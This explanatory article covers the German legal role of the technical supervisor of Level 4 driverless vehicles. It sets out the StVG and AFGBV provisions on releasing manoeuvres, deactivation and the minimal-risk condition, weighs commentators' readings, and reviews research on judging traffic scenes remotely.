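# The technical supervisor of driverless vehicles in Germany: qualifications, staffing and decision authority

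## What the technical supervisor is and where the role sits in German law

The technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht) is the human being whom German road traffic law requires for a driverless vehicle. The supervisor does not steer, but can switch off the vehicle's driving function and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle may not carry out without approval.

Suppose a driverless shuttle on its approved route comes up behind a parked delivery van, and the only way past is across a solid line, which traffic law forbids it to cross. The shuttle stops in the safest place it can reach, turns on its hazard lights and sends a control room a request with a possible path around the van and data on the scene. If a person there judges the path safe, they release the manoeuvre and the shuttle drives around the van by itself. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

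Such a shuttle is at Level 4 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering association, which runs from 0 to 5. Within set limits the system does all of the driving, and at those limits it can always bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help. A Level 3 car still needs a driver who takes over on request, and a Level 5 vehicle would be able to drive wherever a competent human driver can.

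The German statute does not use these level numbers. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, matches Level 3 to what the statute calls "automated" driving and Level 4 to "autonomous" driving in an approved area. The terms are easy to confuse, because until May 2026 the statutory term for Level 3 was "highly or fully automated", and the research service itself heads its pages on Level 4 liability with "fully automated". In older commentary, the section numbers show which kind of driving is meant more reliably than the terms do.

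### The act and the ordinance

The legislature set out the principles in the Road Traffic Act of 1909 (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG), through an amending act of 12 July 2021 that added §§ 1d to 1l. Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the official consolidated text, gives the wording in force since the latest amendment, of 12 May 2026. § 1d defines the terms, § 1e sets the conditions for driverless operation and lists the equipment the vehicle needs, and § 1f sets out the duties of the keeper, supervisor and manufacturer. The remaining sections cover matters such as data storage, test permits and exemptions for the armed forces, the police and the emergency services.

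Under § 1j, the Federal Ministry of Transport may set the details by ordinance, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments sit. The resulting *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV; Gesetze im Internet, 2022) has been in force since 1 July 2022 and was also amended in May 2026. It covers the approval of vehicles and areas, registration and market surveillance, and §§ 12 to 14 set the requirements for the manufacturer, keeper and supervisor.

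The act defines the technical supervisor and the role's duties, while the ordinance sets out who qualifies and what the keeper must provide, though § 14(3) AFGBV also adds a duty to investigate why a vehicle has stopped. The ministry and the Bundesrat can therefore change the required degree or training without a new act of parliament. They cannot give the role to a company or remove one of its two powers by ordinance, because both points are part of the statutory definition. Remote driving, in which someone outside the vehicle steers it in real time, has had its own ordinance since 2025.

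### The definition in § 1d(3)

German law defines the technical supervisor of a vehicle with an autonomous driving function as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation (§ 1e(2) no. 8 StVG) and release driving manoeuvres for it (§ 1e(2) no. 4 and § 1e(3) StVG). The definition is in § 1d(3) StVG.

The technical supervisor must be a natural person, although the German term, *Technische Aufsicht*, literally means "technical supervision" and sounds like the name of a department. The explanatory memorandum to the 2021 bill, part of the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/27439*, states that no institution may take on the task, so that its internal organisation cannot get in the way of the duties. A transport company can therefore own the vehicles, run the control room and employ the staff, but it cannot itself be the technical supervisor. The ordinance is still ambiguous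 in one place, § 13(4) AFGBV, which mentions the person "responsible for" the Technische Aufsicht, as though it were a function. § 14(1) is more careful and fits the act, since it refers to the natural person whom the keeper uses *as* Technische Aufsicht.

Under § 1e(2) no. 8, passengers as well as the technical supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time, which makes it bring itself to a stop. Passengers cannot release manoeuvres, however. Since the definition of a technical supervisor joins the two powers with "and", a passenger who can deactivate the vehicle is not a technical supervisor.

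Release means approving a manoeuvre that the vehicle then carries out itself, whether the vehicle's own system suggested it or the supervisor specified it. The drafters seem to have regarded release as less essential than deactivation. The general part of the Deutscher Bundestag memorandum describes external deactivation as always possible, and release as possible where the developer has implemented it. The definition that parliament enacted has no such reservation, so someone who could only switch the vehicle off would not meet it.

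Under § 1d(3), the supervisor must be able to use both powers but need not watch the road or control the vehicle's movements. This distinguishes the supervisor from a driver. Under § 1a(4) StVG, anyone who activates a Level 3 car's automated function and uses it to control the car counts as the driver, even with both hands off the wheel. §§ 1d to 1l contain no matching rule for the supervisor, and the memorandum states explicitly that there is no driver during autonomous operation.

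### The minimal-risk condition

Most of the supervisor's work begins or ends with a vehicle in the minimal-risk condition (risikominimaler Zustand). Under § 1d(4) StVG, a vehicle is in this condition when, either automatically or at the supervisor's instigation, it has stopped in the safest possible place and turned on its hazard lights. The purpose is to keep occupants, other road users and third parties as safe as possible, with due regard to the surrounding traffic.

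The drafters meant "the safest possible place" as a relative standard. According to the Deutscher Bundestag memorandum, a vehicle that is merely nearing a system limit should, for instance, stop at the next available opportunity rather than brake as if in an emergency. How the vehicle should behave depends partly on how serious the fault is.

§ 1e(2) prescribes the minimal-risk condition in these situations:

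- the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law (no. 3), as in the case of the parked van;
- the supervisor has specified a manoeuvre that would endanger people (no. 5);
- the vehicle reaches a system limit or the edge of its operating area, or a technical fault impairs the driving function (no. 7);
- the supervisor or a passenger deactivates the vehicle (no. 8);
- the radio link breaks off, or someone gains unauthorised access to it (no. 10).

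A vehicle that has lost contact with its technical supervisor may not simply drive on, even if its sensors are working well. The journey requires a connection to a human supervisor, even if that person never has to do anything.

### What the other parties owe the supervisor

The supervisor depends on equipment, documents and permits that come from others. The manufacturer must write an operating manual and offer the people involved in operation training that covers the driving functions and the supervisor's tasks in particular (§ 1f(3) nos. 4 and 5 StVG). It must also prove that the radio link is secure enough. Under Annex 1 of the AFGBV, the manual is meant to ensure safe operation and the supervisor's correct reaction to faults. Annex 3 requires it to set out the roles, rights and duties of everyone involved and the measures to take in a malfunction. The manual reaches the supervisor through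 the keeper. The manufacturer must give it to the keeper when handing over the vehicle, and intentionally or negligently failing to do so is an administrative offence under § 17 no. 4 AFGBV.

The keeper (Halter) is the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account. It must guarantee that someone fulfils the supervisor's tasks (§ 1f(1) no. 3 StVG). Under § 13(6) AFGBV, a keeper who meets the personal requirements may take on the role, and any other keeper must appoint a suitable natural person. A company must always appoint someone because it is not a natural person. The same paragraph requires the keeper to provide what the work requires, above all suitable rooms and IT systems. The ordinance does not specify the furniture of a control room, the number of screens or the length of a shift.

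The Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA) approves the vehicle. Before granting the operating permit, it examines documents including the manual, which contains the instructions the supervisor will work with. It may ask the keeper for the supervisor's name and proof of qualification, as far as it needs them to monitor safe operation (§ 1g(4) StVG). The act now accepts an EU type-approval in place of the national operating permit, but § 9(1) no. 1 of the ordinance (AFGBV), one of the conditions for approving an area, still lists only the KBA's permit or a foreign approval that the KBA has found equivalent.

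A different body approves the operating area, the public roads on which the vehicle may drive itself. The keeper marks out the area and applies to the competent authority, which is an authority under state law or, on trunk roads that the federation administers, the federal road company. This authority also checks the staff. The keeper must prove that deactivation and release are possible in the area at all times, declare that the personnel and material requirements are met, and submit register extracts and a certificate of good conduct for the supervisor (§ 8 AFGBV).

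The ordinance creates no personal licence for technical supervisors comparable to a driving licence. The authority examines the individual as part of the application for approval of an operating area, and the keeper must report every later change of staff without delay. The authority must revoke the approval if the staffing requirements are no longer met or nobody can guarantee deactivation and release (§ 10(1) nos. 3 and 4 AFGBV). A keeper whose only qualified supervisor resigns therefore risks losing the approval.

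### The four duties and the wording on monitoring

§ 1f(2) StVG obliges the supervisor to:

1. assess an alternative manoeuvre that the vehicle system indicates, and release the vehicle for it if the conditions are met;
2. deactivate the autonomous driving function without delay when the vehicle system indicates the need;
3. evaluate the equipment's signals about its own functional status and, where necessary, take measures to secure traffic;
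4. contact the occupants without delay, and take the necessary safety measures, when the vehicle enters the minimal-risk condition.

The list does not include constant observation of the journey, which the act addresses in its requirements for the vehicle. Under § 1e(2) no. 1, the technical equipment must be able to manage the driving task by itself within the defined operating area, without a driver intervening in the controls or the technical supervisor permanently monitoring the journey ("permanent von der Technischen Aufsicht überwacht wird").

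The wording places this requirement on the vehicle. A vehicle that drives safely only while someone watches it does not meet the requirement, so the KBA cannot approve it. The provision does not forbid the supervisor to watch the vehicle, but it does not permit the supervisor to be absent either. The Deutscher Bundestag memorandum states that the supervisor need not monitor the vehicle constantly but must be ready at any time to deactivate it or release a manoeuvre when the vehicle signals the need. The summary by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describes the supervisor as a person who monitors the vehicle from outside, which is less precise than the statute on this point. Annex 1 no. 14 AFGBV is closer to the statute because it assumes that a vehicle in its operating area needs interaction with the supervisor only in exceptional situations.

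By contrast, a vehicle with an autonomous function that drives on a test permit (Erprobungsgenehmigung) needs permanent monitoring by a technical supervisor who is present on site (§ 1i(1) no. 4 StVG). The KBA can exempt test vehicles from § 1e and from most of the ordinance, but § 16(5) AFGBV does not extend that power to § 1i.

So far the test rule has mattered more in practice. Germany already allows robotaxis in principle, as Kizilirmak (2026) notes in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, but on 27 April 2026 the KBA told the parliamentary research service that no vehicle in the country held an operating permit corresponding to Level 4. Volkswagen plans to begin series production of its self-driving ID. Buzz AD in Hanover in 2027, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). In November 2026, idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung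 für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026) reported a test permit for the automated shuttle BumbleB. Anyone who has supervised an autonomous vehicle under such a permit has had to do so on site and continuously, so their experience is poor evidence of how the job will go from a control room.

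## How a manoeuvre is proposed, assessed and released

Several provisions of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) govern the decision to send a shuttle past a parked van. § 1e(2) StVG lists what the vehicle's equipment must be able to do: stop when only a breach of traffic law would let it continue (no. 3), propose a way on and supply data about the scene (no. 4), check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies (no. 5) and signal that it needs a release (no. 9). § 1e(3) covers impairments of the driving task that the equipment cannot resolve alone. § 1f(2) no. 1 sets out the supervisor's duties in this process. These provisions overlap, which causes much of the uncertainty about the supervisor's authority.

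### From the blocked lane to the request

Suppose the street has one lane in each direction and a solid centre line. The van fills the shuttle's lane, so the shuttle can pass only by crossing the line into the oncoming lane. The shuttle must recognise this without help, put itself into the minimal-risk condition and stay there until it receives a release.

Because of the word "only" in no. 3, the supervisor has nothing to release if the shuttle can continue lawfully. If the van is merely waiting at a red light, the shuttle can drive on a minute later. If the lane is wide enough, it can pass without touching the line. The equipment therefore has to classify the scene before the exchange starts. If it makes a mistake, either the shuttle keeps waiting behind a van whose driver has left, or the control room receives an unnecessary request.

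No. 4 refers to possible manoeuvres in the plural, while the explanatory memorandum to the government bill, in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), provides for one or more. The statute requires the accompanying data to enable the supervisor to decide whether to release the proposed manoeuvre, but it does not list specific images or measurements.

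To assess the manoeuvre around the van, the supervisor needs to see the van, the line and the shuttle's proposed path. They also need to see far enough along the oncoming lane to cover the whole time the shuttle will be in it. They need a view to the rear, where another driver may already be pulling out, and some indication of people close to the van. A still picture from the front camera would show why the shuttle had stopped, but not whether it could safely move on.

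According to the memorandum, a human driver in this position makes sure that no oncoming traffic prevents the manoeuvre and watches for other road users. The supervisor has to check the same things, and also that the system has identified the obstacle correctly.

No. 9 requires the request to be visible, audible or otherwise perceptible. The memorandum calls the supervisor's task an *Evidenzkontrolle*, roughly a check on what becomes apparent, as opposed to constant monitoring. Such a check works only if the equipment draws the supervisor's attention to the request. No. 9 also mentions a "sufficient time reserve". In the statute, this phrase most naturally applies to deactivation, but the memorandum extends it to requests for a release and to status signals. The extension hardly matters for the shuttle behind the van, because it has already stopped. It would matter if a shuttle sent its request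 while still approaching the van. The wording does not clearly exclude such an early request, which would shorten the stop.

Shortening the stop may prove important. In Recht Automobil Wirtschaft in September 2021, the lawyers Steven Kleemann and Clemens Arzt doubted that the sequence was realistic. They pictured a vehicle that enters the minimal-risk condition at every obstacle of this kind, proposes a manoeuvre and then has to check the same manoeuvre again. On a street full of delivery vans, that could mean a full stop every few hundred metres.

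### When the supervisor must release

§ 1f(2) no. 1 obliges the supervisor to assess the alternative manoeuvre and to release the vehicle for it as soon as three conditions hold. The vehicle system must indicate the manoeuvre in a way the supervisor can perceive, the data it provides must enable the supervisor to judge the situation, and the manoeuvre must not endanger road safety ("nicht die Verkehrssicherheit gefährdet").

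The government bill had only the first two conditions and did not mention assessment. Read literally, it would have obliged a supervisor with excellent camera images to release the shuttle into the path of an approaching lorry, because the system had displayed the manoeuvre and the data permitted a judgement. The drafters cannot have wanted this, since under their own memorandum the supervisor assesses the manoeuvre first. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021) contains the correction, an amendment by the governing CDU/CSU and SPD groups that added both the duty to assess and the condition on road safety. The transport committee adopted it on 19 May 2021, about two weeks after a public hearing, and it became law that summer.

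If the system displays nothing, the equipment does not meet no. 9. The supervisor then has no duty to release a manoeuvre, and nobody expects them to notice the stop by watching the shuttle. A supervisor who learns of the stop another way, such as from a passenger's call, must still contact the occupants and take the necessary safety measures, because the minimal-risk condition triggers that duty whether or not the system has sent a request.

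The second condition can easily fail behind a tall van, which hides the oncoming lane from the shuttle's front camera as it would from a driver. The supervisor sees the van and the line clearly but cannot tell what is coming. They need not release the manoeuvre, and releasing it on a guess would neglect the duty to assess. The shuttle stays where it is until the data improve.

If the data are good but show a motorcyclist approaching, the third condition is not met and the supervisor must withhold the release. Under the statute, the duty to release the shuttle arises "sobald" (as soon as) the last condition is met, so the supervisor must release it once the motorcyclist has passed and the lane is clear.

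The supervisor therefore may not approve a manoeuvre that they cannot assess or that they consider dangerous. They also may not leave the shuttle standing out of general caution when all three conditions hold. A stationary shuttle is itself an obstacle, with passengers inside and traffic building up behind it. Separate liability rules determine who pays if the supervisor makes a mistake.

§ 1g(1) requires the keeper to store thirteen categories of data, including the number and times of releases and the commands that reach the vehicle from outside. An intervention by the supervisor is one of the events that trigger storage under § 1g(2). The wording that went to the Bundesrat (2021) also obliges the manufacturer to equip the vehicle so that the keeper can store these data. The list enacted in 2021 does not mention camera images, so an investigator could establish from the stored data when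 the supervisor released the shuttle and how good the connection was, but not necessarily what was on the supervisor's screen.

### When the supervisor specifies the manoeuvre

Under § 1e(3), the supervisor can specify the manoeuvre instead of the vehicle proposing it. This applies when "other impairments" prevent the equipment from managing the driving task by itself. The equipment then satisfies the law if it can prompt the supervisor in good time to specify a manoeuvre, lets the supervisor specify one, and carries it out on its own. The act does not prescribe how the supervisor specifies it, which could be by choosing from a menu or marking a path on a map.

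The Bundestag memorandum mainly addresses situations in which the vehicle has already stopped safely but cannot decide whether a particular manoeuvre is permissible. For example, a fault may have left a traffic light permanently red, or the vehicle may have stopped on the hard shoulder when it could drive slowly to the next lay-by to let passengers out. The memorandum excludes brief disturbances that call for an immediate reaction, such as a child running into the road. The vehicle must handle these on its own everywhere in its operating area.

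Nos. 3 and 4 of § 1e(2) plainly cover the solid-line example, because the shuttle could continue only by breaking a rule. The memorandum, however, discusses the example under § 1e(3), and says there that the vehicle should at least propose a manoeuvre, while the supervisor should "as far as possible" also be able to specify one. The text of § 1e(3) instead requires that the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre and does not require the vehicle to propose one. It also states that meeting this requirement is enough to fulfil nos. 1 to 4, so a manufacturer could argue that a shuttle unable to plan a path around the van still meets the law, provided the supervisor can give it one.

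No. 5 requires the equipment to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger road users or bystanders, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter the minimal-risk condition instead. For example, if the supervisor marks a wide path around the van and the shuttle's sensors detect a cyclist whom the camera image does not show, the shuttle stays where it is. Nothing in §§ 1d to 1l lets the supervisor override this result. The vehicle also may not cross the line if the supervisor has declined to release the manoeuvre.

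The supervisor has to consider road safety in general, whereas the check in no. 5 concerns danger to people. A path that would tear the mirror off an empty parked car might therefore pass that check, but the supervisor should reject it, and the accident-avoidance system that no. 2 requires ought to prevent the collision.

It is less clear whether no. 5 also applies when the vehicle proposed the manoeuvre and the supervisor only released it, because the text covers a manoeuvre that the supervisor has specified ("vorgegeben"). Kleemann and Arzt assume in Recht Automobil Wirtschaft that the vehicle must also recheck its own proposals. This is sensible even if no. 5 does not strictly require it, since a lane that was empty when the vehicle proposed the manoeuvre may no longer be empty when the supervisor releases it. The accident-avoidance system has to work throughout the journey in any case.

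For the van, the lawful outcomes are these:

| Scene | What the supervisor does | What the shuttle does |
|---|---|---|
| The oncoming lane is visible and clear | Releases the proposed path | Drives round the van by itself |
| A car is approaching | Withholds the release, then assesses the scene again | Waits with its hazard lights on |
| The van hides the oncoming lane | Withholds the release, or specifies a safe manoeuvre that improves the view | Waits, or checks the specified manoeuvre and carries it out |
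| The proposed path runs too close to a person unloading the van | Specifies a wider path | Checks the path, then drives it or stays put |
| The van drives off | Has no crossing of the line to release | No longer needs to cross the line |

The law does not allow the shuttle to cross the line without a release, or the supervisor to approve the request without looking at the data. These provisions also do not permit the supervisor to steer the shuttle round the van with a joystick, because that is remote driving.

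### How far the vehicle may rely on a release

The developers of a driverless vehicle have to turn these rules into software, and at least one project has found them unclear. Fischer, Hartmann and Bahn (2025) report on this project, IMoGer, in *Simulationsbasierte Absicherung und Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung von automatisierten Fahrzeugen anhand eines praktischen Beispiels*. IMoGer uses the U-Shift, a driverless chassis from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that can carry either a passenger cabin or a freight capsule. Trial operation in a district of Braunschweig is due to start in 2027. At a conference on vehicle approval in November 2025, they quoted nos. 3 to 5 and observed that the interplay between supervisor and driving function was ambiguous, including when the driving function may trust a release.

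The vehicle might check only whether a manoeuvre is technically feasible, for example whether the gap beside a van is wide enough, or it might validate the whole manoeuvre, including the oncoming traffic. If it checks only feasibility, the supervisor has to judge the oncoming traffic from a screen. A vehicle that validates the whole manoeuvre has to understand the scene about as well as the supervisor does, and it is then unclear what the supervisor adds.

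When the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, no. 5 requires the vehicle to check whether it would endanger people, not just whether the vehicle fits through the gap. But Fischer and colleagues note, in discussing the accident-avoidance system, that vehicles can currently detect people reliably and distinguish them from objects only with great technical effort. The check in no. 5 depends on the same ability. If the sensors misclassify a person unloading a van as a stack of crates, the check will pass a manoeuvre that it should have stopped.

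The supervisor and the engineers risk relying on each other. The supervisor may release a doubtful manoeuvre, believing that the shuttle will stop if anything comes, while the engineers may have set the shuttle to treat the release as confirmation that nothing is coming. Fischer and colleagues propose that projects share and discuss examples from their own experience and that the ministry amend the AFGBV. Such an amendment could settle much of this, for example by stating which dangers the equipment must exclude by itself even after a release.

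They also mention that vehicles struggle to recognise real police officers and interpret their hand signals. If an officer stands beside the van and waves traffic across the line, human drivers know to cross it, but the shuttle may still detect only a blocked lane and a person in the road. The supervisor would then have to recognise the officer on the screen.

### Whether a release can permit a breach of traffic rules

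Traffic law forbids the shuttle to cross the solid line, but the supervisor can release a manoeuvre that takes it across. It is open to dispute whether the release legally permits a breach of the rules or only confirms that crossing the line in this situation is not a breach.

The wording of the act supports the first view. No. 3 applies where the vehicle could continue only by violating road traffic law ("Verletzung des Straßenverkehrsrechts"), and no. 4 requires a proposal in that case. If the rules already excused the manoeuvre, there would be no violation and, strictly speaking, no. 4 would never apply. The conditions in § 1f(2) no. 1 also support this view, because they concern safety and do not mention whether the manoeuvre is lawful.

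The Bundestag memorandum supports the second view, under which the supervisor judges what the existing law permits and does not change the law. It gives the supervisor the task of releasing manoeuvres that would violate traffic rules in the abstract but are permissible in the concrete situation, such as driving round a crashed vehicle by way of the oncoming lane. The passage on the solid line describes the vehicle as only supposedly ("vermeintlich") breaking the rules and refers to § 6 of the road traffic regulations (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, StVO), the provision on passing obstacles. The reasoning is evidently that human drivers already deal with such obstacles lawfully, by showing consideration for one another. The technology cannot, at least "initially", recognise when the rules allow this.

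The rest of the act fits this better. No. 2 requires the vehicle to conform to the traffic rules that apply to driving, and nothing in §§ 1d to 1l expressly empowers an employee in a control room to suspend one of them. (The Bundestag committee did change the verb in no. 2 from "einhalten", to comply with, to "entsprechen", to conform to. It would be bold to derive a power to break rules from that.)

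Most commentators have not discussed this point. Kleemann and Arzt write of an obstacle that the vehicle can pass only by violating traffic law. *Autonom und unfallfrei* (Dix, Helmert and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of the supervisor's work by researchers from the Technical University of Dresden and the testing organisation DEKRA, likewise refers to briefly breaking a rule. Both texts describe the manoeuvre as a breach without arguing that it is one, so they are weak evidence for either side.

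The second view seems better. The objection based on the wording is much weaker if "violation" in no. 3 means what the equipment would classify as a violation when it applies the rules in the abstract. On this reading, the shuttle stops because it detects a solid line in its way, and the supervisor decides whether the line actually forbids the manoeuvre in that situation. This also gives the supervisor a task that would still be needed with better sensors.

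The two views lead to the same result for a wreck that will block the lane for an hour. They differ for a van whose driver is visibly unloading two crates and will be gone in a couple of minutes, when the oncoming lane is empty and crossing the line would endanger nobody. If a release can permit a breach, all three conditions hold and the supervisor has to send the shuttle across. If it can only confirm that the rules excuse the manoeuvre, the supervisor must also consider whether they excuse crossing a solid line to save two minutes, which is doubtful. Even on the first view, one could argue that no. 3 does not apply because the shuttle will soon be able to continue without a breach. The act does not specify how long a vehicle must wait before a breach counts as the only way to continue.

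The approval of operating areas sets a related limit. According to the memorandum, places where the vehicle cannot follow the traffic rules, possibly including level crossings without barriers, are unsuitable as operating areas. This suggests that the release is meant for obstacles that nobody could plan for. If vans block the same loading bay every morning and the shuttle regularly has to cross a solid line to pass them, the problem is the route, and the keeper should not expect the supervisor to release the manoeuvre each time.

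Dix and colleagues raise the harder case of a roadworks site where the temporary lane runs along the old solid line, so the vehicle has to drive on the line for some distance instead of crossing it once. They note that this looks no more dangerous than passing the van, but the vehicle would conflict with the rules for much longer, and not every system is likely to manage it. Stopping is not a good option either once the vehicle has entered the site. The statute refers to releasing a manoeuvre but does not specify how long a manoeuvre may last. If the supervisor's task is to confirm what the rules allow here, one judgement about the temporary lane could reasonably cover the whole stretch, as long as the vehicle keeps checking for danger.

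### Judging the scene through a screen

All of this assumes that a person can judge a street from a control room. Dix and colleagues applied existing findings from traffic and work psychology to the government bill as it stood in 2021, before the change to § 1f(2) no. 1. They ran no experiment of their own. Their main concern is how the supervisor comes to understand the scene.

They use the engineer Mica Endsley's three-level model of situation awareness. At the first level, a person perceives the relevant elements, here the van, the line, the shuttle and any other vehicles. At the second, they understand what these mean together, here that the lane is blocked and the shuttle must leave it despite the line. At the third, they project what will happen next, for instance that a car may appear in the oncoming lane while the shuttle is still in it. A driver builds up this awareness continuously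 on the way to the obstacle, but the supervisor starts without it when the request arrives and has to infer it from a selection of images.

In the studies of automated cars that Dix and colleagues cite, drivers who had not been watching the road needed 5 to 8 seconds to perceive the elements of a scene and more than 20 seconds to understand the behaviour of other road users. The delays were longer for remote operators, from 29 to over 162 seconds depending on the problem.

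The larger figures need some caution because they come from a 2004 study of autonomous off-road driving, which used the displays of that time. An operator working out why a vehicle is stuck in rough terrain also has a different task from a supervisor looking at a van. Dix and colleagues illustrate the delay with the 1.35 km that a car covers in 162 seconds at 30 km/h, but the shuttle behind the van is standing still, so the delay causes a queue instead. A slow decision can still create danger because, as Dix and colleagues also point out, each further driverless vehicle that needs its own release makes the queue longer, and the drivers stuck in it feel growing pressure to overtake.

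Errors of judgement are the more serious concern, since they can lead straight to a wrong release. The studies that Dix and colleagues draw on give an idea of their size:

- Drivers who estimated the speed of oncoming vehicles under experimental conditions ranged from 50% too low to 13% too high.
- People's estimates of distance differed by up to 29% depending on whether they sat inside a car or on a chair next to it, with all other conditions the same. Dix and colleagues liken the chair to the supervisor's seat in the control room.
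- An in-depth analysis of 474 accidents found misjudged speed or distance among the causes. It also found that a lack of information, such as a view blocked by buildings, vehicles or weather, increased the risk of an accident.

The first figure can be applied to the van. If the shuttle needs eight seconds to pull out, pass and return to its lane, an oncoming car travelling at 50 km/h will cover about 111 metres in that time. A supervisor who estimates the car's speed at half its true value will expect it to cover 56 metres, and will accept a gap that is far too short. If another four seconds pass between the supervisor's last look and the shuttle's first movement, the car will cover about 167 metres in total. The images must therefore show the road far ahead, and displaying each approaching vehicle's speed on the screen would help more than a sharper picture. The example also shows why the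 shuttle should check the lane again as it pulls out, whatever the supervisor has decided.

None of these studies had people approve a manoeuvre for a driverless road vehicle that had already stopped. They make it plausible that supervisors will be slow at first and will misjudge gaps. They do not show how often this would lead to a wrong release, or how much training and a well-designed display would help.

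Splitting the scene over several screens may add to the problem. According to research cited by Dix and colleagues, drivers notice a hazard in stages. Something unexpected far ahead first catches their attention, then they look at it repeatedly and form an expectation, and only later do they choose a response. A supervisor who sees selected sections on separate monitors can miss the early stages. There is often no sound either, so the supervisor cannot hear a horn or engine that would have warned a driver. Dix and colleagues also worry, though they did not measure this, that a supervisor who feels as if they are playing a computer game may take the decision less seriously.

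An invented scene in the article shows, perhaps more clearly than intended, how easily a release can go wrong. A car has stopped at roadworks beside a solid line. The supervisor confirms the request, opens several camera views and sees other vehicles crossing the line. The rear camera shows a queue whose end is out of sight. Nothing indicates when the oncoming traffic will get its turn. Because the gap to the vehicle in front seems small, the supervisor selects the option to change lanes despite the marking, and the car drives on.

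Dix and colleagues present this as a case with optimal conditions. Under the wording that parliament enacted, the release is questionable because the supervisor does not know whether oncoming traffic is about to set off, so the data hardly permit a judgement on the most important point. Many drivers would follow the vehicle in front, and this usually works, but a supervisor who relies on it is assuming that somebody else has already made the assessment that § 1f(2) no. 1 requires.

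They recommend that the information allow a comprehensive, reliable and valid judgement of the scene, and that the display could highlight the features that matter, as a head-up display does. They also suggest limiting each supervisor to an area, for example within 30 kilometres of the control room, and testing the supervisor's local knowledge. A supervisor who knows the street behind the van knows whether there is a bend or a school entrance just outside the picture. Limiting the area would give less flexibility to operators who want to run several cities from one room.

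Dix and colleagues consider the technical supervisor's work harder than air traffic control in three respects, because distances to other road users are shorter, there is less time to decide and act, and no human partner is at the scene. A controller can ask a pilot what they see, while the supervisor can speak to passengers who have probably paid no more attention to the road than people in a taxi. Dix and colleagues therefore want a proper analysis of the task before anyone sets the formal qualifications.

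Another proposal is that a driverless vehicle should show people outside when it is deactivated or waiting for its supervisor. Hazard lights alone show the driver behind a shuttle only that something is wrong. A sign that the shuttle is awaiting a release and may pull out at any moment would give that driver a reason not to overtake just as the supervisor approves the manoeuvre.

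## Switching off, restarting and recovering a vehicle

A shuttle waiting behind a parked van is in working order and needs only a release to drive on. A stop is harder to end when a part has failed, the connection is lost or a passenger has pressed the stop button. § 1f(2) nos. 2 to 4 StVG set out what the supervisor must do in these cases, and § 14(3) AFGBV determines when the vehicle may move again. The ordinance has the greater practical effect because the keeper may have to send someone out to the vehicle to comply with it.

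### Deactivation

When the vehicle signals that it needs to be deactivated, the supervisor must deactivate it without delay (§ 1f(2) no. 2). Unlike a release, this does not require the supervisor to assess the scene first. The rule is sensible because a needless deactivation usually causes a delay of a few minutes, while a wrong release can send the vehicle into oncoming traffic.

The vehicle will often already be stopping when the signal arrives. Annex 1 no. 5 of the ordinance, in the consolidated text from Gesetze im Internet, requires the vehicle to monitor its own driving equipment continuously and to enter the minimal-risk condition if any equipment it needs for safe driving is impaired. Deactivation by the supervisor is therefore mostly a second safeguard, for faults that the system reports without stopping the vehicle. The statute gives no examples of such faults.

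The supervisor may also deactivate the function without any signal, because § 1e(2) no. 8 requires that deactivation be possible at any time. If a passenger calls over the intercom to report a burning smell while every status display is normal, no. 2 does not apply, but the supervisor can still stop the shuttle and should do so.

Passengers need no reason to press the stop button, but they cannot restart the vehicle. If the vehicle has no conventional controls, such as a steering wheel and pedals, Annex 1 no. 2 allows it to leave the minimal-risk condition only if the technical supervisor initiates this. The supervisor therefore has to act even when a child has pressed the button for fun.

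### Status signals and passengers

The supervisor must evaluate the vehicle's status signals under § 1f(2) no. 3, and therefore has to receive them. A vehicle without conventional controls must report any impairment to the supervisor without delay (Annex 1 no. 5.1). For a vehicle with conventional controls, the annex instead requires a lock that prevents anyone from reactivating the autonomous function while the impairment lasts (no. 5.2). A robotaxi built from an ordinary van has conventional controls but no driver, so its supervisor needs the report just as much. The drafters probably assumed that someone on board could take over the driving.

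The supervisor must also secure traffic where necessary, which is difficult from a control room several kilometres away because the supervisor, unlike a driver, cannot put out a warning triangle. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a list of reform proposals from Germany's digital industry association, includes the rules on breakdowns (§ 15 StVO) and accidents (§ 34 StVO) among those that address a human driver. According to Bitkom, no specific provision treats the driving system or the technical supervisor as equivalent to that driver, so companies have to rely on their own interpretations. For now, "measures to secure traffic" probably means what a person can do remotely: checking that the hazard lights are on, warning people near the vehicle, calling the police and sending staff.

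The supervisor can contact the occupants after a stop (§ 1f(2) no. 4) only if the control room is equipped for it. According to the explanatory memorandum in the draft ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), the control room needs monitors that show the vehicle's surroundings and a means of talking to passengers and other road users. It also needs unmistakable signals that a release or a stop is due, and input devices for both.

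The act does not specify what the supervisor should tell the passengers. On a quiet street it may be best to let them out on the pavement side, but in the middle lane of a ring road they may be safer in their seats. The supervisor has to decide this from camera images, in which speeds and distances are as hard to judge as they are before a release.

### When the radio link fails

All of these duties depend on a connection to the vehicle. If the radio link fails or an intruder gains access to it, the vehicle must enter the minimal-risk condition without waiting for a command (§ 1e(2) no. 10). Annex 1 no. 16 requires state-of-the-art encryption based on open and established standards, and gives TLS 1.3, which also protects web traffic, as an example.

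If the connection to the vehicle fails, the supervisor cannot deactivate the vehicle or speak to the passengers through it, but still has a duty to contact them. Unless the vehicle has a second communication channel or the passengers can telephone the control room, someone has to go to the vehicle.

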